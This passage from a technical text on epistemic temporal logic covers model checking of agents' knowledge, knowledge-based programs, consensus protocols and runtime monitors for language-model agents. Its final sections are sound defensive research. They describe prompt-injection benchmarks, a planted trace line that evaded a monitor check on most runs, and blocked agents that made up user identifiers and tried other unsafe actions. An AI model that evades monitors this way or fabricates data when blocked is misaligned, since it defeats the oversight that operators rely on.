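**Bounded memory.** A model can include each agent's finite memory in its states, and the agents can then be treated as memoryless. If agents a and b each have three possible memory values, the nine states become at most 9 × 3 × 3 = 81. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the length of a memory window. Agent a can make six different observations, so a window of five observations can have 6⁵ = 7,776 different contents. A proof of secrecy against an agent with bounded memory does not carry over to an agent that remembers more.

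**Without "until" (U)**, the language also loses F and G, and a formula with d next-step operators refers only to the first d + 1 positions. A program can therefore search through beginnings of runs of that length one at a time, without storing a collection of sets. Van der Meyden and Shilov proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete in this case, even with common knowledge, because the chain of snapshots has to fit into a fixed number of steps. The restriction matters little in the lost-write example, where nothing happens after position 3, but it rules out requirements about an agent that keeps running.

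**Positive formulas about the past.** In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio consider formulas without future operators that must hold at every position. They call a formula *positive* if it is built from basic facts and their negations with "and", "or", K, H and Y. The requirement G(report → K_a stored) is positive, since the G in front is implicit. For a model with |S| states and a positive formula of length |φ|, their method takes time |S|^(2|φ|). For a fixed formula, this is polynomial in the size of the model, whatever the alternation depth.

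The saving is possible because a single run is enough to refute a claim of knowledge. To show that K_b K_a φ is false, the program needs the actual run, a second run that b cannot tell from it, and a third that a cannot tell from the second and on which φ is false. The program can follow all three at once, so with 10 states it has 1,000 combinations to consider instead of 2^1,024 collections of sets.

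In one example, a sender passes a bit to a receiver over a channel that takes either no time or one time step, and the model has six states. After the receiver has held the bit for one time step, it knows that the sender knows that the receiver has the bit. After n time steps, "the receiver knows that the sender knows" can be repeated n times in that statement. Checking the statement for n = 1 took earlier methods at least 2^(2⁶) computation steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, while the new bound is 6¹², or about 2 billion. For n = 2, the earlier methods needed a tower of four twos with the 6 at the top, and the new bound is about 10¹⁴.

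The method also works for detection within D steps, although P is not among the positive operators. The program looks for two runs that are the same to a, one with a fault D steps ago and the other with no fault so far. It does not work for eventual detection, because a counterexample needs a look-alike run at every later position, and these can all be different runs. Claims of ignorance are also more expensive. To refute "a does not know the secret", the program has to show that the secret event occurred on *every* run that looks the same to a, which brings back the information sets. For *negative* formulas, which say only what agents consider possible, the bound of Cohen and Lomuscio is exponential in the size of the model, again whatever the nesting. (They also use the term "alternation depth", but for switches between "considers possible" and negation, so their numbers differ from those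 used here.)

### Branching time and comparisons between runs

Branching-time formulas can express that something is still possible, for example that a confirmation could still arrive. For agents with perfect recall, CTL*K adds such formulas to LTLK without raising the complexity class. Restricting the language to CTLK lowers the complexity only for memoryless agents. CTLK requires a path quantifier directly in front of each temporal operator, so it cannot express a requirement such as "on every run on which the network keeps recovering, the agent finds out".

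LTLK can imitate path quantifiers with an extra agent o that sees the whole state at every position. With perfect recall, o considers possible exactly the runs that match the actual one so far, so K_o φ means that φ is true on every continuation. "A confirmation is still possible" becomes ¬K_o ¬F confirmed. Because o counts as another agent, "Agent a knows that a confirmation is still possible" has depth 2 in this form but depth 1 in CTL*K, so using CTL*K can remove an exponential from the complexity of checking.

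HyperLTL and HyperCTL* go in another direction. Their formulas name several runs and compare them directly, with p[x] meaning that p is true now on run x. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, prove that HyperCTL* and CTL*K are incomparable: each can express something that the other cannot. Their HyperLTL example is

∃x ∃y. p[x] U (p[x] ∧ ¬p[y] ∧ X G(p[x] ↔ p[y])).

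The formula is true if there are two runs x and y and a position at which p is true on x and false on y, p has been true on x until then, and the two runs agree about p at every later position. Knowledge operators can compare runs only through what an agent has observed so far, and they cannot keep comparing the same two runs indefinitely.

In the other direction, for an agent c that sees nothing but counts steps, X F K_c ¬p means that p is false on all runs at the same later position. In HyperCTL*, a quantifier evaluated after the start of a run covers only runs that share the present history, so it excludes runs that branched off earlier. In HyperLTL, all quantifiers come at the beginning of the formula.

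Bozzelli and colleagues remove both limits by adding past operators and a quantifier over all runs. In the resulting logic, K_a φ becomes "φ is true on every run that has so far matched the current one on the facts visible to a". The logic can also express what a and b would know if they pooled their observations, so the earlier requirement about two sensors no longer needs a third agent. Model checking remains decidable but non-elementary, with a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how often the quantifiers alternate. Some papers state that HyperLTL can already express LTLK, which is true under a more permissive semantics where the quantified runs may carry facts that are not in the model.

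### Choosing a fragment

1. Write the requirement in LTLK with the memory the agents really have, and count the changes of agent. At depth 1, start with perfect recall.
2. If the requirement is that an agent knows something now or by a deadline, look for a counterexample by following two runs side by side. Use information sets for eventual detection and for secrecy.
3. If a past operator occurs inside K, add a fact to the model that records the past event.
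4. At depth 2 or more, look for a condition that is true exactly when the inner agent knows, and check the two resulting formulas separately.
5. If the requirement mentions common knowledge and the agents have perfect recall, find out whether all communication is by broadcast or whether a fixed number of steps is enough. Otherwise, replace common knowledge by the few levels of knowledge that the agents' actions depend on.
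6. If the check is still too expensive, give the agents less memory, unless the requirement is that an agent must not know something.
7. Use CTL*K if the requirement is about what is still possible, and a logic with quantifiers over runs only if it compares runs in ways that no agent's observations can express.

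## Model-checking tools and the problems they have handled

Several research groups have built model checkers for knowledge, so an engineer doesn't have to program the search for counterexamples. The tools include MCK, which Gammie and van der Meyden presented in 2004; MCMAS, which Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi described in 2009; and VerICS, from the Polish Academy of Sciences.

### What the tools accept

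| | MCK | MCMAS | VerICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | variables, and program code for the environment and each agent | variables, actions, a protocol and update rules for each agent | a network of automata, with or without clocks |
| Agents' memory | none, clock, or synchronous perfect recall | none | none |
| Time | linear and branching | branching (CTLK), and ATL | branching, with prototypes for LTLK |
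| Main methods | decision diagrams and satisfiability solvers | decision diagrams | satisfiability solvers, with decision diagrams for LTLK |

The row on memory follows the 2013 paper *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*. Most of the details about MCMAS and VerICS follow the 2015 survey by Lomuscio and Penczek.

To model the lost write in MCK, the engineer could declare a variable *record* with the values pending, stored and lost, and a variable *reply* for the tool's answer. Every variable has a finite range, so the model is finite. She then writes code for one step of the environment. If two conditions in a branching statement hold at once, either branch may run, so the same request can end up stored or lost. She marks *reply* as observable for agent a and leaves *record* hidden. A keyword in front of each formula selects the memory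 assumption.

The input language of MCMAS, ISPL, follows the definition of an interpreted system part by part. Its formulas need path quantifiers, so G(lost → F K_a lost) becomes AG(lost → AF K_a lost), where A means "on every continuation". Agents in MCMAS are memoryless, so the engineer has to build any memory or clock into the model's variables.

### Decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* stores a set of states, each written as a row of bits, as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about those bits. The questions come in a fixed order, and the path for each state ends in 1 if the state is in the set and 0 otherwise. A full chart for three bits has seven questions and eight endings. The tool shrinks it by merging identical parts and dropping every question whose answer makes no difference. For the condition "a, or both b and c", three questions remain.

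In a model with 30 yes-or-no variables, *lost* may be true in 536,870,912 combinations, but the diagram for this set contains only one question, whether *lost* is true. The tool can compute intersections, complements and successors on the diagrams without listing any states. To evaluate K_a φ for a memoryless agent *a*, it takes the set of states where φ is false, adds every state that *a* cannot distinguish from one of them, and removes the result from the reachable states.

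The size of a diagram depends on the order of its questions. Suppose an agent's observation has ten bits, and the tool needs a diagram to determine whether two states look the same to the agent. If the questions cover the first bit of both states, then the second bit of both, and so on, the diagram needs 30 questions. If they cover all ten bits of one state before the other, it needs 3,069, because it has to keep track of every possible combination of those ten bits. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools rely on rules of thumb. Lomuscio and Penczek put the usual limit for MCMAS at around 10¹² reachable states.

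### Bounded search with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability solver takes a formula of propositional logic and looks for values of its variables that make it true. In *bounded model checking*, the tool writes a formula that describes a counterexample with at most k steps. The formula has a separate copy of the state variables for each position from 0 to k and requires each copy to follow from the one before. If the counterexample depends on what an agent cannot rule out, the formula also describes another path from the start to a state that looks the same to the agent. The tool begins with a small k and increases it until the solver finds a counterexample or the engineer stops the search.

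The requirement G(lost → F K_a lost) is false in the nine-state model with a memoryless agent, but an engineer who stopped at k = 2 would not see a counterexample. A counterexample has to continue forever, so the tool looks for a path whose last state leads back to a state already on it. There is no such path with k = 1 or k = 2. With k = 3, the solver can find r4, which ends in the loop at L-end, along with a second path to S-end, which agent a cannot distinguish from L-end.

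A bounded search can also miss a failure of knowledge, because a state that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one may lie beyond the bound. Suppose a's screen keeps showing "found" even after another program deletes the record at position 50. If a is memoryless, it cannot tell position 2 from position 50, so at position 2 it does not know that the record is stored. A search with k = 10 misses this because its paths are too short to reach position 50.

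An unsuccessful search therefore does not rule out longer counterexamples. Lomuscio and Penczek note that, for the branching-time formulas they treat, such a search proves there is no counterexample only when the bound k reaches the size of the model. VerICS typically handles k between 10 and 40, in models with 10⁶ to 10⁵⁰ states. A small bound can be enough if the engineer has a separate argument that nothing new happens later, as in the lost write after position 3. VerICS also has a slower-growing alternative with no bound, in which the solver helps compute all the states where a formula holds.

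The bounded method works for requirements that an agent must know something, because a single look-alike run can refute a claim of knowledge. It doesn't work directly for secrecy, because one such run can't refute a claim that the agent doesn't know something.

### Which method is faster for LTLK

*Bounded Model Checking for Linear Time Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (Męski, Penczek and Szreter, 2012) compares its own method, which uses decision diagrams and was prototyped in VerICS, with the solver-based search in MCK. The tests were a faulty pipeline, a faulty controller for trains that share a tunnel, and the dining cryptographers. The paper's method starts from the initial state, adds the states one step further away in each round, and checks for a counterexample each time. If it runs out of new states without finding one, it has covered the whole model and proved that no counterexample exists.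 The axes of the paper's graphs extend to 100 pipeline nodes, 1,000 trains and 100 cryptographers, with times of up to 10,000 seconds.

The outcome depended heavily on how they modelled the agents' steps:

- **All agents act at every step:** MCK's solver was faster in most cases, though the times were usually of the same order of magnitude. A solver does not have to store all the states it has explored.
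- **One action at a time (*interleaving*):** the diagrams in VerICS beat MCK on most benchmarks, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and most clearly on the trains. MCK, however, was still using the first kind of model.

On the pipeline problem, MCK performed best for a formula without knowledge operators, and the interleaved version of VerICS performed best for a formula with the K (knowledge) operator. Męski and colleagues suggest that each K splits the check into smaller tasks. They also cite a comparison in which both methods used interleaved models and the method based on decision diagrams did better overall. They call their results preliminary and note that the choice of model can change whether a counterexample exists. The engineer should therefore choose interleaving because her agents take turns, and treat the speed as a secondary benefit.

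Interleaving also allows a shortcut called *partial order reduction*. If two actions do not affect each other, the tool can often explore them in only one order. Lomuscio and Penczek report a reduction from more than 2,048 states to 39 when checking, for ten trains, that a train in the tunnel knows no other train is there. The method applies only to formulas without X. For the dining cryptographers, it helped substantially with LTLK but made almost no difference with CTLK.

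### Programs that test for knowledge

An engineer can also write a *knowledge-based program*, whose instructions test what an agent knows, for example "if K_a stored, report success". A computer can't run it directly, because what agent a knows depends on which runs are possible, and those depend on what the program does. The engineer has to replace each knowledge test with a condition on variables that the agent can see. The result is an *implementation* if, in the system the finished program generates, each condition is true exactly when the knowledge formula it replaced is true.

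This circularity means that some knowledge-based programs have several implementations or none. Suppose an agent decides once, at the start, whether to send a report. "Report if you know that you will report" has two implementations, one that always reports and one that never does. "Report if you know that you will never report" has none, because an agent that reports cannot know that it never will, and so should have stayed silent, while an agent that never reports knows this and so should have reported.

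The problem disappears if the tests contain no temporal operators and the agents have a clock or synchronous perfect recall. There is then exactly one implementation, apart from different ways of writing the same behaviour. MCK can construct it for programs that end after a fixed number of steps:

1. Collect the possible initial states.
2. Evaluate the knowledge tests for the current step, counting only the collected states as look-alikes. For each test, find the observations that make it true and write them as a condition.
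3. Run one step of the program with these conditions filled in, collect the states it can reach, and return to step 2.

This procedure avoids circularity because what an agent knows at one step depends only on earlier steps, whose tests MCK has already replaced. In the lost-write example, the collection at position 2 contains four states, and the test K_a stored becomes the condition *found*. At position 3, an agent with only a clock observes nothing on any run, so the same test becomes "false". For perfect recall, MCK adds a variable for each past observation, and the test becomes "found at position 2".

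### Consensus protocols

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) uses MCK to study how unreliable computers can agree on a value. Each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and the agents exchange messages in rounds. Up to t of them may fail. An agent that crashes may send only some of its messages in that round and sends none afterwards. The agents that do not fail must all decide on the same value, and some agent must have started with it. In the simultaneous version, they must also decide in the same round.

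For agents to decide on 0 simultaneously, each has to be sure that the others are deciding on 0 at that moment, that the others are sure of this too, and so on. The knowledge-based program therefore uses a form of common knowledge. Because an agent may not know whether it is faulty, "agent i believes φ" means K_i(i ∈ N → φ), where N is the set of nonfaulty agents. φ is common belief if all agents in N believe φ, all of them believe that they all do, and so on. Each agent waits until it believes that, for some value v, it is common belief that somebody started with v. It then decides on the smallest such v. An implementation of this program is optimal for the messages and variables it uses, meaning that no other protocol with the same messages and variables decides earlier in some runs without deciding later in others.

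The simplest protocol in the study is FloodSet, from Nancy Lynch's textbook *Distributed Algorithms*. Each agent keeps the set of values it has seen, sends this set to everyone in each round, and decides on the lowest value after t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of agents that may crash. MCK showed that agents sometimes wait longer than they need to. With three agents, two of which may crash, they could decide after two rounds instead of three. In general, n − 1 rounds are enough for n agents if t is at least n − 1. Either one of those rounds passes without a crash, after which all surviving agents have the same set, or n − 1 agents have crashed and only one is left, so no disagreement is possible. If t is smaller than n − 1, the textbook rule is already optimal.

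In a second protocol, agents also count the messages they received in the latest round, including their own. MCK found one more opportunity to stop early. An agent that counts only one message is the sole survivor and can decide at once, but a count of two does not help. Remembering the previous count brought no further gain, although it does help if agents may decide at different times. A mathematical analysis has since confirmed these findings for any number of agents.

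These are some of the running times in seconds, with two possible values and a limit of ten minutes. "Check" means testing a given condition, and "synthesis" means having MCK construct the condition.

| Agents | Possible crashes | FloodSet, check | FloodSet, synthesis | With count, check | With count, synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 24 |
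| 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 23 | 121 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 340 | 28 | over 600 |
| 5 | 2 | 35 | 162 | over 600 | over 600 |
| 5 | 5 | 72 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 |
| 6 | 1 | 73 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 |
| 6 | 2 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 |

Longer runs would not have helped much, since many of the unfinished cases had run for up to two days in earlier tests. Remembering the previous count raised the time for checking three agents to between four and five minutes, and checking four was infeasible. The number of rounds made little difference. Alpturer and colleagues point to the n(n − 1) messages in each round and say that decision diagrams tend to handle only 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables.

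Much of the difficulty comes from checking knowledge conditions. MCK could not check the knowledge condition for even three agents in a more elaborate protocol by Dwork and Moses, which tracks the failures that agents have discovered. With a satisfiability solver, however, it checked the ordinary requirements of agreement for five agents with up to four failures in 2 minutes and 5 seconds. The solver-based method could not handle the knowledge condition, which involves common knowledge and ignorance.

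Alpturer and colleagues also synthesized protocols for agents that may decide at different times. An agent decides on 0 if it started with 0 or knows that somebody has just decided on 0. It decides on 1 if it knows that nobody is deciding on 0, and otherwise it waits. Although this program needs no common knowledge, synthesis succeeded for at most three agents, taking from 11 seconds to 3 minutes. When agents also counted how many others had started with 1, synthesis succeeded for only two agents.

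Results for three or four agents do not prove anything about larger systems, so Alpturer and colleagues recommend using the tool to find conjectures. The engineer synthesizes conditions for the smallest cases, guesses the general rule, checks the guess on slightly larger cases, and proves it by hand. As of 2025, Alpturer and colleagues knew of no other model checker that could synthesize implementations of knowledge-based programs.

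### Finding a condition through failed checks

Before MCK could find the conditions itself, people had to guess them. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, did this for a protocol that lets three agents broadcast anonymously. The agents run the dining cryptographers' procedure six times, using the first three rounds to reserve slots and the last three to send one bit per slot. A round's public result is 1 if an odd number of agents contributed a 1, and 0 otherwise. A slot requested by two agents therefore gives 0, while a slot requested by all three gives 1, the same result as a single request.

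They wanted to know when an agent with perfect recall knows that exactly one agent has requested slot s. It took three guesses:

1. *Slot s shows 1, and so does another slot.* This rules out three requests for s. MCK returned a case in which C1 and C3 request slot 3 and C2 requests slot 1. C1 sees a 0 in the slot it requested, so it knows that exactly one other agent wanted that slot and that the third agent has slot 1 to itself.
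2. *As before, or slot s shows 1 and the agent requested a different slot, which shows 0.* MCK returned a case in which only C3 requests a slot. C1 and C2 know they requested nothing, so the 1 must come from a single agent.
3. *As before, or slot s shows 1 and the agent did not request s.* This guess passed.

Here the failed checks revealed knowledge that the condition had missed, so each new guess added a case to the previous one. Another failed check revealed an information leak that the researchers had not expected. If all three agents send in the same slot, with bits 1, 1 and 0, the result is 0. An agent that sent 1 can then work out that the other two sent different bits, even though the transmission failed. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden report that some checks of protocols with around 20 steps took hours.

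### Reading a counterexample

The designers of Herbivore, a system based on this protocol, had written that every collision would become evident during either reservation or transmission. As a requirement about knowledge, this means that an agent whose slot has a conflict knows of the conflict by the end. MCK found that the requirement fails if all three agents request slot 2 and send a 1. To explain the failure, one needs a second run:

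| | Actual run | Run that C1 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that request slot 2 | C1, C2 and C3 | C1 only |
| Reservation results | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bits sent in slot 2 | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Transmission results | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Conflict | yes | no |

C1 also hears the individual announcements, but these can be the same in both runs if the coin that only C2 and C3 can see lands the other way in the slot 2 rounds. (Herbivore adds a checksum to its messages, which would expose most collisions between longer messages, but not between three identical ones.)

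A counterexample to "a knows φ" must contain two runs. On the first, a is required to know φ. The second looks the same to a under the chosen memory assumption, but φ is false there. If the tool prints only the first run, the engineer can find the second by adding a's observations from the first to the model as a constraint and asking for a run on which φ is false.

The second run also shows that she could add an observation to distinguish it from the first. For example, a second attempt to read the record might distinguish r3 from r4. If the second run cannot occur in the real system, she should correct the model instead.

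If the failed requirement was that b must *not* know a secret, then the secret event has occurred on every run in the model that looks the same to b. To check this result, the engineer needs b's information set and should look for a real run that the model has left out.

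## Monitoring what a running AI agent can know

Model checking covers every possible run before the agent starts, while *runtime verification* follows a single run as it happens. A program called a monitor reads the observations one at a time and reports whether they answer a given question. For questions about knowledge, most of the analysis needed to build a monitor is already done. For example, the table of agent a's eight information sets works as a monitor for K_a lost. Bollig describes monitoring in general as an advance analysis that builds the monitor, followed by a live phase that only runs it.

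Monitoring a running agent takes less computation than model checking. A model checker may have to go through every information set the agent could ever have, but a monitor keeps only the current one and updates it. Nested knowledge still takes a lot of computation to monitor.

### Three verdicts

Suppose the engineer wants a verdict on G ¬lost, the claim that no write is lost at any point in the run. The monitor can't simply evaluate K_a G ¬lost at each step, because at position 5 this formula covers only position 5 and later. Bollig therefore refers back to the start of the run. For any property φ, let

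φ̂ = P(¬Y ⊤ ∧ φ).

Since ¬Y ⊤ is true only at position 0, φ̂ means that φ was true at the start, and it has the same truth value at every position of a run. The monitor's verdict is

- *true* if K_a φ̂ holds,
- *false* if K_a ¬φ̂ holds,
- *undecided*, written "?", if neither holds.

By the truth law, K_a φ̂ and K_a ¬φ̂ cannot both hold. With perfect recall, a verdict of true or false is also final, because further observations can only rule out runs that fit the log so far, and the truth value of φ̂ doesn't change along any remaining run.

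In the nine-state model, with φ = G ¬lost, a run on which the check returns "missing" gives these verdicts:

| Position | a sees | Runs that fit a's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sent | r1, r2, r3, r4 | ? |
| 1 | accepted | r1, r2, r3, r4 | ? |
| 2 | missing | r2 | false |
| 3 onwards | nothing | r2 | false |

If the check returns "found" instead, only r1 fits and the verdict is true from position 2. After a time-out, r3 and r4 always remain indistinguishable to a, so the verdict stays "?". A monitor that reads b's observations never reaches a verdict.

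The verdict "true" depends on the model, in which a stored record stays stored. Classical runtime verification uses no model and assumes that the monitor can observe every fact and that any sequence of events is possible. G ¬lost can then turn out false but never true, because a loss could always come later. If *lost* is hidden as well, every log fits both a run with a loss and a run without one, so the verdict is always "?". A monitor therefore needs a model to reach any verdict about facts it cannot observe.

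### Properties that no finite log settles

Bollig calls a property *monitorable*, for a given model and agent, if every log the agent can have has some continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. In the nine-state model, G ¬lost is not monitorable for agent a, because a log that ends in a time-out has no such continuation. A monitorable property may still never get a verdict. For example, F confirmed is monitorable without a model because a confirmation could arrive at any moment and make the verdict true, but if none ever arrives, the monitor outputs "?" forever.

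Some properties can't be decided from any finite log. Examples are GF p, which means that p happens infinitely often, and Pnueli's G(request → F grant). If a monitor sees all requests and grants but has no model of the system, then however long its log is, the run might still satisfy Pnueli's property by continuing with a grant and no further requests, or violate it by continuing with a request that the system never grants. Adding a deadline, as in G(request → F≤10 grant), makes a violation visible ten steps after the neglected request.

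An engineer can use Bollig's test before deployment to find out whether a monitor might become unable to reach a verdict. The test combines the monitors for φ̂ and ¬φ̂ with a machine that recognises the logs the system can produce, and checks whether a verdict is reachable from every state of the combination. In the lost-write example, the test fails because no verdict is reachable after the time-out, which is a reason to let the agent check again.

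### Three different questions

Suppose that a's check times out on r3, where the database holds the record, and that a then tells its user that the record is saved. An outside observer, o, has the database's own log. One can ask about what the agent knew, about what the observer knows, or about whether the agent followed its rules, and the answers differ:

| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
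| Did the agent know that the record was stored? | K_a stored | no, because r4 also fits its log |
| Does the observer know? | K_o stored | yes, from the database's log |
| Did the agent obey the rule "report only after 'found'"? | G(report → P found) | no |

The rule mentions only visible events, so a monitor can check it without evaluating K. The rule can replace K_a stored because, in this model, "found" proves that the record is stored and stays stored. If another program can delete the record, an agent can obey the rule and still report something it doesn't know.

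The observer can also know less than the agent, for example if the log contains the tool calls but not their results. In a system with several agents, a central log usually contains more than any one of them has seen. Bollig (2026) points out in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* that an event may appear earlier in some log and still be unknown to the agent that has to decide.

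### What monitors for language-model agents check in 2026

Specifications for these agents use temporal logic more often than any other formal approach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies and finds that 13 of them use temporal logic as their formal basis. The paper's classification has no category for epistemic logic.

Several systems apply temporal rules to conversations or tool calls. TemporalGuard, which the overview *SoK* (2026) describes, treats a conversation as a run and checks rules with past operators. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses formulas built with F and X to check for attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules over several turns. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), Amazon has recently added support for temporal policies.

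As of December 2026, no published system seems to evaluate a knowledge operator on a running language-model agent, though two come close. In Bollig's causal past logic, a program's branching conditions can use past operators and refer to the latest event of another agent, provided that news of it could have reached the agent that decides. These conditions concern information that has arrived, but they don't quantify over the runs an agent cannot rule out, so the programmer would have to know that "found" implies *stored* and write the condition accordingly.

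*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) maintains a model from dynamic epistemic logic during a conversation. A language model translates each utterance into operations such as "observe" or "revise", and a symbolic program records which claims depend on which others. Before a reply is sent, the program checks that every claim it depends on is still accepted. On a test in which newer facts replace older ones, this raised five models' accuracy on simple questions from a range of 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98. The check only follows the recorded dependencies and does not evaluate any knowledge formula. If someone claims that the record is stored and nobody disputes it, a reply that repeats the claim can pass.

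### Enforcing temporal rules with Agent-C

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, shows what temporal rules can do without K. Developers write rules about what has to happen before or after a tool call. In a shop, for instance, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified the user by e-mail, and only if the order exists and belongs to that user. Agent-C keeps a trace of tool inputs, outputs and tool state, and it intervenes while the language model is still writing its next call:

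1. It parses the unfinished text into a proposed tool call.
2. It queries the state of the tools if a rule requires this.
3. A solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with this call added.
4. If not, the model generates again, with a penalty on the rejected text, until it produces a compliant call or reaches a retry limit.

For models that are available only through a company's interface, Agent-C cannot control individual tokens and has the model redo whole calls.

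Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Agent-C raised the share of runs that complied with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both since superseded. Open-weight models complied in an average of 37.8% of runs without protection, 73.8% with a second language model as judge, 82.3% with AgentSpec (an earlier rule system), and 100% with Agent-C.

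The 100% follows from the design, which never lets a non-compliant call through. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, although some of this gain may reflect fewer violations, since a task counted only if the agent complied. Blocking alone can produce much worse results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of two open-weight models in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up user identifiers and tried other unsafe actions.

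Agent-C's state queries can use facts that are not in the agent's history, such as the original payment method for an order. In the lost-write example, a rule could allow a success report only if the database holds the record. This would prevent false reports, but the agent could still report success after a time-out on r3 without knowing that the record was stored. The rule enforces G(report → stored), but G(report → K_a stored) is still violated. The agent would also observe the guard's response. If the guard refuses the report on r4 and gives the reason, the agent learns that the write was lost, so a model of the guarded agent has to include these refusals.

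### What a log must record

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how well temporal rules work on existing traces by replaying runs from agent-security benchmarks through MonPoly. MonPoly is an established monitor whose rules can refer to particular objects and time limits. Five general rules required earlier approval for risky actions: deleting things, switching off protections, paying, sending data out and changing device settings.

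The rules flagged 347 of 483 attack chains (71.8%) in STAC, a collection in which individually harmless tool calls add up to an attack. In AgentDojo, where planted instructions are meant to divert the agent, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), including 79.2% of the harmless runs on banking tasks.

These false alarms came from AgentDojo's traces, not from the logic. The traces contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true and the rules flagged every risky type of action. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They conclude that the contents of the trace matter as much to formal monitoring as the expressive power of the rule language.

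Adding the knowledge operator K would not have helped. If a system never records approvals, its log is consistent with runs that had an approval and with runs that didn't. A knowledge monitor would therefore return "?", whereas the temporal rule is evaluated as if nobody approved.

Richer traces allowed more selective rules, such as one about where the agent got the recipient of a payment. But an attacker can write into a trace, and a single planted line defeated a simple version of this check on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The evasion stopped working once the check tied each value to the lookup that produced it.

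*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives a test for whether a log contains enough information to answer a question. A monitor can always answer correctly from the log if and only if all possible histories that produce the same log have the same answer. For a yes-or-no question φ about the run so far, this is the requirement G W_o φ, where o is an observer who remembers exactly what the log contains.

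Ferrando's examples show how a log can fail this test. If the log doesn't identify which task an approval is for, approval for one task looks like approval for another. If it drops routine events, an approval that is too old can satisfy a rule such as "approved within the last six events". A model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval. The log also has to separate attempts from completed effects, since a blocked request is an attempt that changed nothing. For the lost write, it needs separate entries for "request sent", "request accepted" and "record stored".

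### What a knowledge monitor still needs

A monitor for K_a needs a credible set of possible runs, because extra or missing runs distort its verdicts just as they distort a model check. The language model is hard to model formally, but its tools and the program around it are often simple enough, as in the running example. A live monitor can also expose some modelling errors. If the information set becomes empty, no modelled run fits the log, and the monitor should report a modelling error instead of a verdict.

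The monitor also has to translate text into facts. *MENTOR* (2026), which checks tool calls against rules taken from a manual, ties each fact to a tool and a test on the call or its outcome, and labels free-text outcomes from a fixed list. Such translations go wrong easily. If a translator labels the reply "no matching record" as *found*, the monitor records that the agent knows the record is stored, even though the agent has read the opposite. Kekatos and colleagues initially searched for approvals with keywords that included "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated tools for Slack, a messaging service. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

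One remedy is to model such errors in the monitor's input. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for monitors whose input may repeat, lose, swap or corrupt events. One operator expresses what the observations so far determine, and others express what holds after further observations. These operators make it possible to define and compare three common notions of monitorability. The work is theoretical and doesn't deal with language-model agents.

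The monitor needs a record of what was in the agent's context at each step. A log of tool results shows what the agent received, but the software may have later cut or summarised those results. The monitor can reconstruct the context only if the log also includes every truncation, the text of every summary and whatever the agent read back from its notes.

Without this record, the engineer can still run the monitor with perfect recall on everything that reached the agent, which gives an upper limit on what the agent knows. If the complete log doesn't establish that the record is stored, the agent doesn't know it, so the monitor can catch a success report after a time-out. But if "found" appeared 200 steps ago, the monitor can't confirm that the agent still knows the record is stored.

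## When the logic says an agent knows and the agent cannot use it

An agent's context can determine facts that the agent cannot work out. Suppose agent a reads a 617-digit number n in a tool result, and n is the product of two large primes, like the numbers used in RSA encryption. Let *nine* stand for "the smaller prime factor of n ends in 9", and suppose *nine* is true. On every run where a has seen the same digits, n has the same factors. So *nine* is true at every point that a cannot distinguish from the present one, and K_a nine holds as soon as a has read n. But a may have no method for finding the factors in any useful time.

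Hintikka called this problem *logical omniscience*. It comes from the closure law and the rule that an agent knows whatever is true throughout the model. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that no change to the relation ∼_a removes it. For example, a memoryless agent still knows *nine* while it looks at n.

### Accepting the result

One can accept this and claim no more for K than its definition supports. On the external reading of knowledge, K_a nine means only that the digits of n rule out every other answer. All the laws and algorithms stay the same. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, find this reading adequate for many analyses of networks, but they object that an agent can base its actions only on what it can compute.

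In their example, A keeps sending a message to B until B acknowledges it. Before the acknowledgement arrives, A may receive a message from a third agent, C, that C could have sent only if B already had A's message. From then on A knows, in the sense of K, that B has the message. But A's program tests only for the acknowledgement, so A keeps sending. A designer who says "A stops once it knows" usually means that A stops once it receives the acknowledgement.

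This reading also makes secrecy requirements too strict where encryption is involved. Suppose b receives the result of the database check encrypted with a public key but lacks the secret key. The encrypted text and the public key together determine the result, so K_b lost is true on r2 and the requirement G ¬K_b lost fails. A model checker would report a leak, although b cannot read the message.

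### Awareness

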